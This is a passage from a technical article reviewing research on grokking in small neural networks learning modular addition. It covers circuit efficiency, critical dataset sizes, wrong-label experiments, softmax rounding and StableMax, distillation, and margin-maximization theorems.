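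The fitted laws imply that no network should consistently grok when the prime is large enough. The number of training examples grows roughly with the square of the prime, so it takes ever larger networks to memorize them quickly. But larger networks also generalize faster, while the memorization time never falls below about three epochs in the fitted law. To find the limit, Song and Ye set the two times equal. With x = 15.5 f, the condition is

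x − 1.11 ln x = R(p)

where R(p) depends only on the prime and falls as the prime grows. The left side is smallest at x = 1.11, where it is 0.99. R(p) falls to this value at p = 167.9, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193, and for larger primes the equation has no solution.

Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried produced a delay in all ten seeds. For primes between 173 and 191, five combinations of size and prime did, so the limit is only approximate. The laws also predict that the delay can return with fewer training examples, because these take less time to memorize. For a prime of 197, a consistent delay appeared at about 760,000 parameters when they trained on 40% of the pairs and at about 110,000 when they trained on 25%.

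The delay that disappears is a few epochs long. At the predicted limit, both laws give a time of about nine epochs, so small details of scoring could decide which comes first. For the prime 197, eight of the ten networks with a hidden size of 316 still had a delay, typically of one epoch. Direct measurements of the two times gave a crossing at about 12 million parameters, although the fitted laws give none for this prime. The laws predicted the trend correctly but extrapolate poorly to individual primes.

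The effect of the training share is more useful for the efficiency account. To grok, a network needs enough examples for the rule to be more efficient than memorizing, but few enough that it can memorize them first, so the dataset size has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Manir and Rupa's *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the sums modulo 97 for training, because with larger shares the networks generalized without the usual delay. The limit varies with the set-up, since Nanda and colleagues' network took thousands of epochs to generalize with a 30% share.

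### Why published thresholds disagree

For addition modulo 113, the published thresholds differ by as much as a factor of five.

| Experiment | Hidden size | Starting weights | Training examples | Share of all 12,769 sums | Result at this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, ungrokking | 128 | A network that already generalizes | 800–1,000 | 6–8% | Some runs settle near 70% test accuracy |
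| Varma and colleagues, semi-grokking | 128 | Random | 1,500–2,050 | 12–16% | From no generalization to perfect test accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues | 64 | Random | 3,000 | 23% | Nearly perfect average test accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 | Random | 4,000 | 31% | Nearly perfect average test accuracy |

The experiments differ in hidden size, starting point, the accuracy that counts as success, and training time. One of Varma's networks generalized perfectly from 12% of the sums, but only after about 18 million epochs, while Huang's team plots training over tens of thousands of epochs.

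Training time could account for much of the difference between these thresholds. In the permutation task of Power and colleagues, each 1% less data made generalization take 40–50% longer. If the same holds here, a network trained for ten times as many epochs could generalize from 6 to 7 percentage points less data, and one trained for a thousand times as many could generalize from 17 to 21 points less. The highest threshold in the table is 19 points above the 12% from which Varma's network generalized. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect, because the delay seems to grow faster on small datasets.

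Training time could also explain part of the effect of hidden size. Halving the hidden size leaves roughly a quarter to a third of the parameters, and by Song and Ye's law the network then takes about four times as long to generalize. At the rate Power's team found, offsetting this delay would take about 440 to 530 more examples, about half of the 1,000 additional examples that Huang's smallest networks needed. This estimate is only a rough guide because it combines results from three different tasks.

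Other reported limits, such as the 25% minimum given by Singh and colleagues, have the same problem. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that a network learning modular arithmetic grokked with 33%, 31% and 30% of the data, taking longer with fewer examples. If training had ended earlier, 31% might have looked like the minimum.

Longer training can distinguish the two kinds of threshold. The threshold should keep falling with more training if the network ran out of time, but not if memorizing is more efficient below it. A quicker test is to start from a network that already generalizes, as in the ungrokking experiments. For example, one could train a network with a hidden size of 32 on all the sums and then continue on only 2,600 of them. If it still generalizes, Huang's threshold of 4,000 reflects how hard the rule is to find, not how efficient it is.

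By this standard, the 6–8% from ungrokking is the best available estimate of where the two circuits are equally efficient. But it applies to rules that the networks learned from the full table, and it would be too low if some runs had not finished losing the rule.

A shortage of data can also make a network seem too small for its task. Ootani's network learned ab + cd modulo 10 almost perfectly with 40% of the possible inputs, but failed in all ten runs with about 8%.

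### How many examples are enough when the weights are small

An experiment with a fixed training time cannot rule out that a longer run would generalize from fewer examples. A theorem about every network that fits the data avoids this problem because it holds however long training takes. Mohamadi and colleagues prove such a theorem for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input.

They limit the max norm, which is the size of the largest weight, instead of the ordinary parameter norm. For weights of 3 and 4, for example, the max norm is 4. Doubling every weight in their network multiplies the logits by eight, so its scaling exponent is 3. The normalized margin on an example is therefore the correct logit minus the highest wrong logit, divided by the cube of the max norm. The normalized margin for a whole training set is the smallest value on any of its examples.

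The proof has two parts. First, Mohamadi and colleagues construct a network from sines and cosines that solves the task with a large normalized margin. Second, they show that any network that fits n randomly chosen training examples with a margin of at least that order has a test error of at most about

√(p^(5/3) / n)

where the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A number of examples somewhat above p^(5/3) is therefore enough when p is large. As there are p² possible sums, the share a network needs shrinks in proportion to 1/p^(1/3), so it halves when the modulus becomes eight times as large. In the kernel regime, early in training, the share needed for a low squared error cannot shrink in this way, however large the modulus is.

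The theorem also implies that a memorizing network, one that fits this many examples but still gets many unseen sums wrong, must have a much smaller normalized margin than the constructed solution, so it needs larger weights to give the correct answer the same lead. This is very close to the second condition of the efficiency account, with the largest weight in place of the parameter norm. The substitution is reasonable because optimizers such as AdamW, which Varma's team used, tend to limit the largest weight.

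But the theorem gives only a sufficient number of examples. It doesn't prove that memorizing is more efficient when there are fewer, so it doesn't establish a critical dataset size or predict ungrokking. It is also not very informative for a modulus as small as 113. For that modulus, p^(5/3) is about 2,640, or 21% of all sums, which looks similar to the experimental thresholds, but the missing constant could make the real figure much larger. Even with a constant of 1 and no logarithmic factors, the formula would allow a test error of 45% for a network trained on as many examples as there are sums.

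The growth rate is easier to test than the exact number of examples needed. In Mohamadi's experiments, this number grew about as the formula predicts, and the largest weight did not increase with the modulus. Ootani found that the share of inputs needed rose with the modulus, from about 10% for ab + cd modulo 7 to between 20% and 40% modulo 10. This does not contradict the theorem, in which the table of sums grows with the modulus. Ootani's inputs were always the digits 0 to 9, so a larger modulus added possible answers but no new inputs.

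Ungrokking would be a good way to test how fast the critical size grows with the modulus p, since it depends less on how long a network takes to find the rule. If the critical size grows like p^(5/3), a network that computes sums modulo 227 should lose the rule at about 3.2 times as many examples as one that computes them modulo 113. If the critical size is instead a constant share of all sums, the factor should be about 4.

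## Training on wrong labels: one network that memorizes and generalizes

The efficiency account explains grokking in terms of a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, but the two are hard to tell apart in a network trained on correct labels. Both give the right answers on the training set, and little of the memorizing circuit may remain after grokking. Wrong labels help with both problems, because a network can fit randomly chosen wrong answers only by storing them. If the same network also gets unseen sums right, it is memorizing and generalizing at once, and researchers can look for the parts responsible for each.

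### What wrong labels do to the competition

If all the training labels are correct, a network can drop memorization once it has learned the rule, because the rule fits every training example. If some labels are wrong, it has three main options. The table applies the invented example from earlier sections to 4,000 training examples, 35% of which have wrong labels. In that example, the rule has a squared norm of 100 and each stored answer adds 1/16.

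| Solution | Right labels | Wrong labels | Unseen sums | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store every answer | Fits | Fits | Fails | 250 |
| Rule plus stored exceptions | Fits | Fits | Succeeds | 187.5 |
| Rule alone | Fits | Misses | Succeeds | 100 |

The first two solutions fit every label, so weight decay favors the one with the smaller norm. The rule only removes the need to store the right labels, so the critical size of 1,600 applies to the number of right labels. The true critical number should be higher, because a stored exception has to outweigh the rule's answer. If that takes twice the logit, each exception adds 3.17 times as much squared norm (with the simulation's exponent of 1.2). The second solution then has a squared norm of 377, and storing every answer gives a smaller norm.

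The rule alone has the smallest norm but cannot bring the cross-entropy near zero. With a modulus of 97 and 35% wrong labels, its lowest possible loss is about 2.2, reached when the rule's answer gets a probability of 65% and the other answers share the rest equally. Memorizing the wrong labels removes this loss but adds norm, so the strength of weight decay should determine whether the network memorizes them. As decay gets stronger, the network should first lose the memorized labels and eventually the rule as well. When all the labels are correct, the strength of decay should not affect which circuit the network ends up with.

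*Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports runs of a two-layer network at different strengths of weight decay, trained on 80% of all sums with 10% of the labels wrong. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label and got almost no test sums right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it fitted nearly all the labels and got nearly all the test sums right. At 0.0005 it still generalized but forgot the wrong labels, and at 0.001 training did not converge.

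### Periodic neurons and the rest

In *To grok or not to grok*, Darshil Doshi and colleagues mapped the outcomes much more fully. They trained a two-layer network to add modulo 97, using 500 hidden neurons that square their input. They varied the training set from 10% to 90% of all sums and the share of wrong labels from 0 to 90%. They then sorted the results by accuracy. These are their thresholds for 35% wrong labels.

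| Regime | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | What the network has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | At least 90% | At least 90% | The rule and most of the wrong labels |
| Partial inversion | 70–90% | At least 90% | The rule and some of the wrong labels |
| Full inversion | Below 70% | At least 90% | The rule only |
| Memorization | At least 90% | Below 90% | The training labels only |
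| Forgetting or confusion | Below 90% | Below 90% | Neither |

"Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. This happens because the network gives the true answers to wrongly labeled sums, and training counts those answers as errors. When trained on half of all sums, with 35% of the labels wrong, the network showed coexistence without weight decay, partial inversion at a weight decay strength of 5, and full inversion at 15. At 20, it learned the rule, but then its weights shrank to almost zero and it lost what it had learned.

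These networks minimized squared error, and the coexistence of memorization and generalization without weight decay may depend on that loss. When Doshi and colleagues switched to cross-entropy, the loss assumed in the efficiency account, they found similar regimes but needed far more regularization. With cross-entropy, inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay strengths.

To find out which neurons do what, they scored each neuron by how periodic its weights are. The trigonometric rule needs neurons whose weights rise and fall like a cosine as the input number increases. A Fourier transform splits a neuron's weights into frequencies, and the score is the sum of the squared shares of the frequency components:

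score = s₁² + s₂² + …, where the shares s₁, s₂, … add up to 1

A neuron concentrated entirely in one component scores 1, and one spread evenly over ten scores 0.1. In coexistence, the scores formed separate high and low groups. Weight decay moved neurons from the low group to the high one, and in full inversion the low group had almost disappeared.

Doshi's team then removed neurons one at a time from a trained network in coexistence. When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy on the wrong labels fell while accuracy on the test sums and the right labels stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, test accuracy fell, and accuracy on the right labels fell sooner than accuracy on the wrong ones. This difference between right and wrong labels supports the second solution in the table above. If the least periodic neurons had stored every training answer, removing the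 most periodic ones would have affected right and wrong labels about equally.

The competition is visible in the logits on wrongly labeled sums, which have two peaks, one at the wrong label and one at the true answer. The wrong label's peak is higher without weight decay, about equal at a weight decay of 5, and much lower at 15. In the network trained with a weight decay of 5, removing the periodic neurons increased accuracy on the wrong labels, as one would expect if the two groups of neurons push the logits toward different answers.

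Like weight decay, dropout favored the rule, moving neurons into the periodic group. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the rule survives the random loss of neurons because a network of 500 neurons has several for each of the 49 frequencies, whereas stored answers have no such backup. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor, left the low-scoring neurons in place but gave them smaller factors. A shift from memorization to the rule is therefore not by itself evidence that parameter norm caused it. However, full inversion did require weight decay in the transformers and three-layer networks that Doshi and colleagues tried.

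Stronger weight decay also let the networks generalize from smaller training sets. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction that the critical size is independent of weight decay, because that prediction assumes both circuits fit every label. Training also lasted only 2,000 steps, so the networks with weak decay may have needed more steps to generalize.

### A rule hidden under 80% wrong labels

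Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used a much larger share of wrong labels. They trained two-layer networks with up to 4,097 neurons on half of all sums modulo 113 for 200,000 epochs, using cross-entropy and weight decay. In the most extreme runs, 80% of the labels were wrong, which left about 1,280 correct ones, or 10% of all sums. The rule is still the best available pattern because it matches 20% of the labels, while a rival such as a + b + 1 would match 0.7%.

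The networks did poorly on unseen sums, but Liu and Lu found that the wide ones had learned the rule. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and removed every other frequency from all of its weights. The filtered network had nearly perfect test accuracy. A second network, made from the removed frequencies, still reproduced most of the wrong labels and hardly generalized.

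The filter supplies part of the rule itself, because it forces each neuron to use a single frequency. But the rule also requires the phases of the cosines to match, so the phases for the two inputs must add up to the phase for the output. The filter doesn't change the phases, and they matched approximately, though less well with more wrong labels. This suggests that the rule was already in the network before filtering. A network trained only on random labels would be a good control, since filtering it should produce nothing useful.

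If 1,280 right labels were enough for the rule to need less parameter norm than memorizing them, even with 5,100 exceptions to store, then on the efficiency account the critical dataset size for these networks must be low. It would be close to the 800 to 1,000 examples at which the transformers of Varma's team lost the rule. The architectures differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Liu and Lu also tried to split the networks by neuron. They ranked the neurons by periodicity, or by the largest contribution each could make to the output, and kept the number of top neurons that gave the best validation accuracy. They also took the fewest bottom neurons needed to reproduce the wrong labels. In wide networks, the two groups did not overlap. The top group generalized somewhat better than the full network, but the gain was far smaller than with the frequency filter. Filtering the top group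 also worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the neurons left out must have carried part of the rule.

Doshi's networks show one way this can happen. Neurons that square their input produce the cosine of a + b − c along with several unwanted terms, which cancel only approximately across the periodic neurons. With little or no weight decay, the low-scoring neurons stored wrong labels and also helped cancel what was left of those terms. Removing these neurons left test accuracy high, but test loss rose at some points and fell at others as they were removed.

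The frequency filter also helped in a transformer, though less. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 36.8% on the wrong labels and from 100% to 98.1% on the right labels, while test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

One of their observations fits the account less well. Early in training, the networks learned wrong labels slightly faster than right ones, but a circuit that only stores answers should learn both equally fast. Liu and Lu explain that the two sets of examples push the weights in partly opposite directions, and that each example in the smaller set can get a stronger push. The effect was brief when they repeated the experiment on images of handwritten digits with 5% wrong labels. After one epoch, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones. After two, it matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and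 46.3% of the right ones.

### Six or eight neurons take over

The clearest physical separation comes from a different task with no wrong labels. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied sparse parity. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, which the network had to discover. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, using weight decay and five random seeds, and it grokked.

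At each point in training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights as long as every prediction stayed the same. The number of neurons left fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. At the end, six neurons remained in three runs and eight in the other two.

Merrill and colleagues then traced these final neurons back through training. Their average norm was about the same as the other neurons' until shortly before the jump, when it rose rapidly while the others' slowly shrank. They also tested how well each group alone reproduced the full network's answers on unseen inputs. The small group came to match those answers completely at the jump, while the rest of the network matched them less and less.

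This resembles the efficiency account, in which one circuit replaces another, but it is weaker evidence that efficiency is the reason. Merrill and colleagues did not compare how much norm each group needs for the same output, and they identified the small group by its role at the end of training. They think the growth in norm probably caused the takeover, but they did not intervene to test this.

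Memorization and generalization may separate more cleanly in parity than in modular addition because the parity rule needs so few neurons. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 have eight combinations, and one neuron per combination is enough. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six neurons and presented one with four, which none of their runs found. Modular addition needs the combined output of many periodic neurons.

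The researchers also trained a small transformer on addition and division to see what it learns before grokking. On addition, its early test accuracy matched the share of test sums that also appeared in the training set in the opposite order. On division, where order matters, early test accuracy was near zero. So the network had already generalized slightly before grokking, by learning that a + b equals b + a.

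### What the account needs

Varma's team assumes that the circuits' squared norms and logits add up, which Varma concedes is unrealistic because real circuits share weights. He told Filan that the overlap is "way more than random", probably because some weights start out large and both circuits learn to use them. When Filan asked whether the network simply turns one circuit down and the other up, Varma said the circuits may be closer to cannibalizing each other.

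But circuits can share weights and still have separate norms. Suppose a network has two weights, 3 and 1. The rule contributes 2 and 2 to them, and memorization contributes 1 and −1. Both circuits use both weights, yet their squared norms, 8 and 2, add up to the network's squared norm of 10 because the two contributions are at right angles. Different frequencies are also at right angles. Each method of splitting a network therefore satisfies different parts of the model.

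| Method | Do the squared norms add up? | Do the logits add up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By neuron, in two-layer networks | Yes | Yes | Works well with 35% wrong labels in Doshi's networks, less well with 80% in Liu and Lu's |
| By frequency within each neuron | Yes | No | Recovers the rule even with 80% wrong labels |
| By projecting the logits onto cosines, as Varma's team did | Gives no norms | Yes | Measures the rule's share of the output, with some error |

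Only the split by neuron matches the model completely, but it fails to isolate the rule in the hardest case. The split by frequency does isolate the rule in that case. However, the neurons respond nonlinearly, so the logits of its two parts do not add up to those of the full network. The model therefore approximates some networks fairly well and others poorly.

Much of the efficiency account does not depend on whether the memorizing and generalizing circuits could exist side by side in separate weights, because the critical dataset size comes from comparing two whole networks. The account requires a trade-off in which a network under weight decay relies more on the rule as the number of examples grows. The rising logit ratio in the ungrokking runs shows this trade-off, and Varma and colleagues measured the ratio without assigning any of the network's weights to either circuit.

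Such a trade-off can exist even in a simpler model that has no separate parts for memorizing and generalizing. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyze networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusts only the output weights. Most of the labels follow a linear rule, and the rest are random "facts" that the network has to store. Each first-layer unit's response to its input has a linear part, which helps with the rule, and a nonlinear part, which helps with storing facts. Each output weight multiplies both parts of its unit's response, so no output weight is used for only one task.

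A wide enough network of this kind can store every fact if the weight penalty is close to zero. A stronger penalty makes it forget facts but can, up to a point, help it learn the rule. How much it has to forget depends on the balance between the linear and nonlinear parts of its response. With squared error, Farné and colleagues derive a balance at which the network stores every fact and still reaches the lowest test error possible for this type of model. If the response is more linear than that, the network can reach the same error only by forgetting some of the facts.

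Only the predictions about mixtures, such as how two circuits share the norm and when semi-grokking can last, require the circuits to be separate. If the circuits can reuse each other's weights, a mixture needs less squared norm than the sum of what each circuit needs alone, and networks should stay mixed over a wider range of dataset sizes. If the circuits interfere, a mixture needs more than that sum, and one circuit should dominate more often.

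One could measure this by training networks on data with some wrong labels, so that they learn the rule and also store a known number of exceptions. One would then compare their squared norm with the sum of the squared norms of two networks, one that only learns the rule and one that only stores the exceptions. The comparison would have to account for the larger logits needed for the exceptions to outweigh the rule.

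## Grokking without weight decay

In the efficiency account, weight decay makes a network leave a memorized solution. Without it, large weights carry no penalty, and the account doesn't explain why a network would switch. Yet some networks grok without weight decay, and in some of them the parameter norm rises as they begin to generalize. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, but say it shows that the explanation is incomplete, not that it is wrong. They suspect that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits, even when nothing penalizes the norm.

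### Early reports

Power and colleagues turned weight decay off for their million-step run on division to show how late generalization can begin. In their comparison of training methods on permutations, some generalization also occurred without weight decay within 100,000 steps when a large share of the table was used for training, even when each update used the entire training set and so had no batch noise.

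Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, looked for what could take the place of weight decay. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after 100,000 steps. In between, the norm of the last layer repeatedly grew quickly while the training loss was low, then leveled off after the loss spiked and the network got some training examples wrong. The network's internal features changed little while the norm was growing and rapidly when it stopped. Thilak's team calls each cycle a slingshot and reports that, without regularization, grokking almost always happened at the start of one.

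Their main test varies ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero. Raising ε removed both the slingshots and the generalization. With the highest value, 0.00001, the network did not generalize in 500,000 updates. But gradients are tiny late in training, so a larger ε also shrinks the updates, and these networks may have stopped learning. Varma and colleagues point out that most of their own networks grokked without slingshots. Those networks had weight decay, though, so slingshots could still matter without it.

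Other networks do not grok without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues conclude from their one-layer transformers that grokking requires both regularization and limited data. They also write that weaker decay makes grokking slower, but the epoch counts they report show the opposite, with about 3,000 at a strength of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0, perhaps because the labels were swapped.

### Rounding errors that stop learning

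In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) explain why weight decay seems necessary in some experiments and not in others. They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without regularization. Test accuracy never rose when they used 40% of the sums as training data, and with larger training sets it began to rise and then stopped. They attribute both failures to rounding in the softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities.

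Computers usually store such numbers with 24 binary digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 still gives exactly 1. Before adding up the exponentials, the program subtracts the highest logit from every logit, which gives the right answer a term of e⁰ = 1. If every wrong answer's logit is 16 lower, each contributes e⁻¹⁶, or about 0.0000001, and the total stays at 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the example no longer pushes the right answer's logit up. Prieto's team calls this softmax collapse. In double precision, the right answer's logit must lead by about 36 for this to happen. In the simulation with two lookup tables, weight decay kept the lead on training examples at about 9.

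Test accuracy stopped improving when softmax collapse began. In double precision, the collapse came later and test accuracy reached a higher level. Manually removing the gradient for the right answers while a network was partway through generalizing stopped its progress in much the same way.

To avoid the collapse, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. They call the result StableMax:

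probability of answer i = s(zᵢ) / Σⱼ s(zⱼ), with s(z) = z + 1 for z ≥ 0 and s(z) = 1/(1 − z) for z < 0

where zᵢ is the logit of answer i. With this change, the network trained on 40% of the sums grokked without any regularization, while its parameter norm rose substantially. Its output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in networks that learn the trigonometric rule with weight decay. This is the clearest evidence that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary.

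Besides preventing rounding errors, however, StableMax reduces how much the network gains from simply scaling up its existing logits. Suppose two answers have logits of 10 and 5. Under the ordinary softmax, the first has a probability of 99.3%, and doubling both logits raises it to 99.995%. Under StableMax, the same doubling raises it only from 64.7% to 65.6%. To get much higher, the network has to push the wrong answer's logit below zero. Double precision is a cleaner test of the rounding explanation because it leaves the loss function unchanged, but it did not produce grokking at 40%. Rounding may therefore be only part of the reason the ordinary softmax fails there.

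Prieto's team also asked why the logits grow so large in the first place. Once a network has perfect training accuracy, its updates point mostly along its current weights, especially in the output layer. Such updates scale up the logits without changing any answer. The team wrote an optimizer that removes this part of the gradient g and keeps only the part perpendicular to the weight vector θ:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

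A transformer trained with this version of gradient descent and no weight decay learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 iterations, without a memorization phase.

Prieto and colleagues conclude that the main roles of weight decay are to prevent rounding errors and to stop the useless scaling. But their optimizer also fits the efficiency account well. A small step at right angles to the weights hardly changes their norm. If the norm is 10, a step of 0.1 increases it to only 10.0005. When the norm is nearly constant, a network that already gets every training answer right can lower its loss only by getting larger leads from the same norm, which means becoming more efficient. The result is harder to reconcile with the account's third condition, that the rule is slower to learn, because much of the delay here seems to come from how ordinary training uses its updates.

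The delay also depends on how the network receives the numbers. When Prieto's team gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own separate input, training and test accuracy rose together without regularization. The team attributes this to the inputs being harder to memorize.

The choice of loss matters for a similar reason. Squared error penalizes logits that overshoot their target, so a network cannot keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits. This may be why Doshi's networks trained with wrong labels could learn the rule without weight decay under squared error but needed far more regularization under cross-entropy. However, Prieto's networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize under squared error without regularization.

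### A teacher modulo 113 and a student modulo 107

The most direct attack on the efficiency account comes from Singh and colleagues, whose experiments with two moduli came up in connection with ungrokking. They used knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, trains to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Both were one-layer transformers. The teacher first grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113 from 35% of the table. The student then trained on the same operation modulo 107, with

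total loss = (1 − β) × cross-entropy on the true answers + β × divergence from the teacher's probabilities

where β sets how much the teacher counts. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A temperature setting softens both sets, so that the less likely answers count for more.

The input was a sequence of four symbols: the two numbers, the operator and the modulus. The networks gave their answer at the last symbol, but the student matched the teacher at the operator. At that position, this type of transformer has processed the two numbers but not yet the modulus. Singh's team chose this position so that the student would learn something about addition in general rather than addition modulo 113.

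Each experiment compared Adam without weight decay to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, whose strength was set to 1. All runs used StableMax for the cross-entropy.

| Share of the sums modulo 107 | True answers only | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Generalizes with weight decay, but not without it in 15,000 iterations | Generalizes sooner, with or without weight decay |
| 25% | Does not generalize | Generalizes |
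| 20% | Does not generalize in 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay | Generalizes with or without weight decay, but better with it |

In the students without weight decay, the parameter norm rose continuously. The pattern also held for a larger transformer that had to learn both moduli. The transformer failed when it trained on true answers with too few examples for one modulus. It succeeded when it trained only on the outputs of two smaller networks, one for each modulus, though not quite perfectly when the data for the second modulus were at 25%.

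Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking. They list the efficiency account among the theories their results contradict.

Their results contradict the claims that grokking always needs weight decay and that the norm must always fall. But in these comparisons, every student that generalized without weight decay had a teacher. When trained only on the true answers, networks using Adam without weight decay failed to generalize at both 30% and 20%, even though StableMax prevented the rounding errors. The runs by Prieto's team are therefore better evidence that a network can grok from ordinary labels alone without weight decay.

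A teacher changes the training signal in at least two ways, one of which is to limit how large the logits should be. This is part of what weight decay does. When the label is a single true answer, cross-entropy always falls as that answer's logit gets further ahead of the others. But if the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, the student's divergence from the teacher is lowest when its logit for the first answer leads by ln 9, or about 2.2, and increases beyond that. Singh's team lists this label smoothing as a regularizing effect of distillation. Smoothing alone is probably not enough to explain the results, because when Prieto and colleagues smoothed the labels without a teacher, their network generalized only partly.

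The teacher also provides much more information about each example. A true answer modulo 107 carries 6.7 bits, while the teacher gives a probability for every possible answer. A student that memorizes has to store all these probabilities for each pair of numbers, whereas one that computes with angles, as the teacher does, could produce them all with a single mechanism. Distillation may therefore make memorizing less efficient and lower the critical dataset size. Nobody has measured whether it does, but when we explain grokking by circuit efficiency, we cannot assume that the critical size for ordinary labels also applies to a teacher's outputs.

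### Why a growing norm can go with growing efficiency

Singh and colleagues compare each student's final norm with its own starting norm. The efficiency account compares two circuits that produce the same logits. A network's norm can grow while the norm it needs for a given lead falls, as in this invented example with a scaling exponent of 2:

| Solution | Norm | Smallest lead on a training example | Lead ÷ norm² | Norm needed for a lead of 9 |
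|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized, early in training | 30 | 9 | 0.01 | 30 |
| Rule, later in training | 40 | 64 | 0.04 | 15 |

The norm rises by a third, but the rule is twice as efficient. The fourth column is the normalized margin, here with the ordinary norm in place of the largest weight. With a scaling exponent of κ, the norm needed for a lead of 1 is

P = (normalized margin)^(−1/κ)

which is 10 for the memorized solution and 5 for the rule. This is the same kind of quantity as P in the simulation with two lookup tables, except that it uses the lead instead of the correct logit. A larger normalized margin therefore means greater efficiency.

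Singh's team plots the norms without the corresponding logits, so readers can't tell from its curves whether efficiency rose or fell. The efficiency account would be wrong about these networks only if the generalizing solution needed more norm than the memorized one to give the correct answer's logit the same lead over the others.

The absolute size of the norm is a poor guide to when a network will generalize. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports that five types of network, all trained with weight decay, generalized when their typical weight had shrunk to about 0.022. Networks with two different activation functions generalized at almost the same value, although one reached it 6.9 times sooner. But such a threshold cannot be universal, because the networks trained with StableMax generalized as their norm grew. More generally, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dichotomy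 of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every answer the same in many networks, so these networks can compute the same things at any norm.

### Gradient descent and the normalized margin

A theorem by Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, gives a reason to expect the norm and the efficiency to grow together when there is no weight decay. It has four main conditions:

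- The network is homogeneous, which means that it has a single scaling exponent κ, as ReLU networks without added constants do.
- The loss shrinks exponentially as the leads grow. Ordinary cross-entropy meets this condition.
- At some point in training, the loss falls below a threshold low enough to guarantee that every training answer is right.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem also covers ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps, but only if the activation function is smooth, which excludes ReLU.

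From that point on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls. The loss goes to zero, the norm grows without limit, and the smoothed margin approaches the real one.

For a simple exponential loss, the smoothed margin is ln(1/L) / norm^κ, where L is the sum of e^(−lead) over the training examples. The real margin uses the smallest lead instead of ln(1/L). With 3,830 examples, these two quantities differ by at most ln 3,830, or about 8.3, and this difference matters less as the leads grow.

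The proof splits the motion of the weights into a part that makes them longer and a part that turns them. Growth in length alone scales up all the leads together, and the smoothed margin does not fall. Turning improves it, because for gradient flow

growth rate of ln(smoothed margin) ≥ κ × (turning speed)² / (growth rate of ln(norm))

and the right side is never negative. In the long run, the direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

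minimize the norm, subject to a lead of at least 1 on every training example

The solution to this problem is the most efficient way to fit the training set. Training without weight decay therefore tends toward efficiency, and the theorem predicts a growing norm.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution with the largest margin. The first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) can also hold at points with smaller margins. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent doesn't reach the largest margin. A memorized solution could be such a point, and a network that reached it could stay there forever.

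StableMax also violates the second condition. If the right answer has a logit of z and the 112 wrong ones have −z, the loss is about 112/(1 + z)² for large z, which shrinks much more slowly than an exponential. The theorem therefore covers neither Singh's students nor the networks that Prieto's team trained with StableMax. A weaker argument still applies to plain gradient descent with any smooth loss. The part of each small step that changes the direction of the weight vector moves it toward a lower loss at the current norm. This favors efficiency locally but does not guarantee where training ends up.

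### Why it takes so long

Without weight decay, the tendency toward a larger margin can be extremely weak. Under the conditions of the theorem, the norm eventually grows in proportion to (ln t)^(1/κ), where t is the training time. If κ is 2, going from a thousand to a million steps raises the norm by only about 41%. Lyu and Li saw this slow growth when they trained an image network on handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012.

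Lyu and colleagues tested the effect on addition modulo 97, training a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on 40% of the sums. With a weight decay of 0.0001, test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly 10 million steps. Without weight decay, they had to raise the learning rate as the loss fell, because no computer could finish the run at a constant rate. Test accuracy still reached 100%, but climbed gradually as the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

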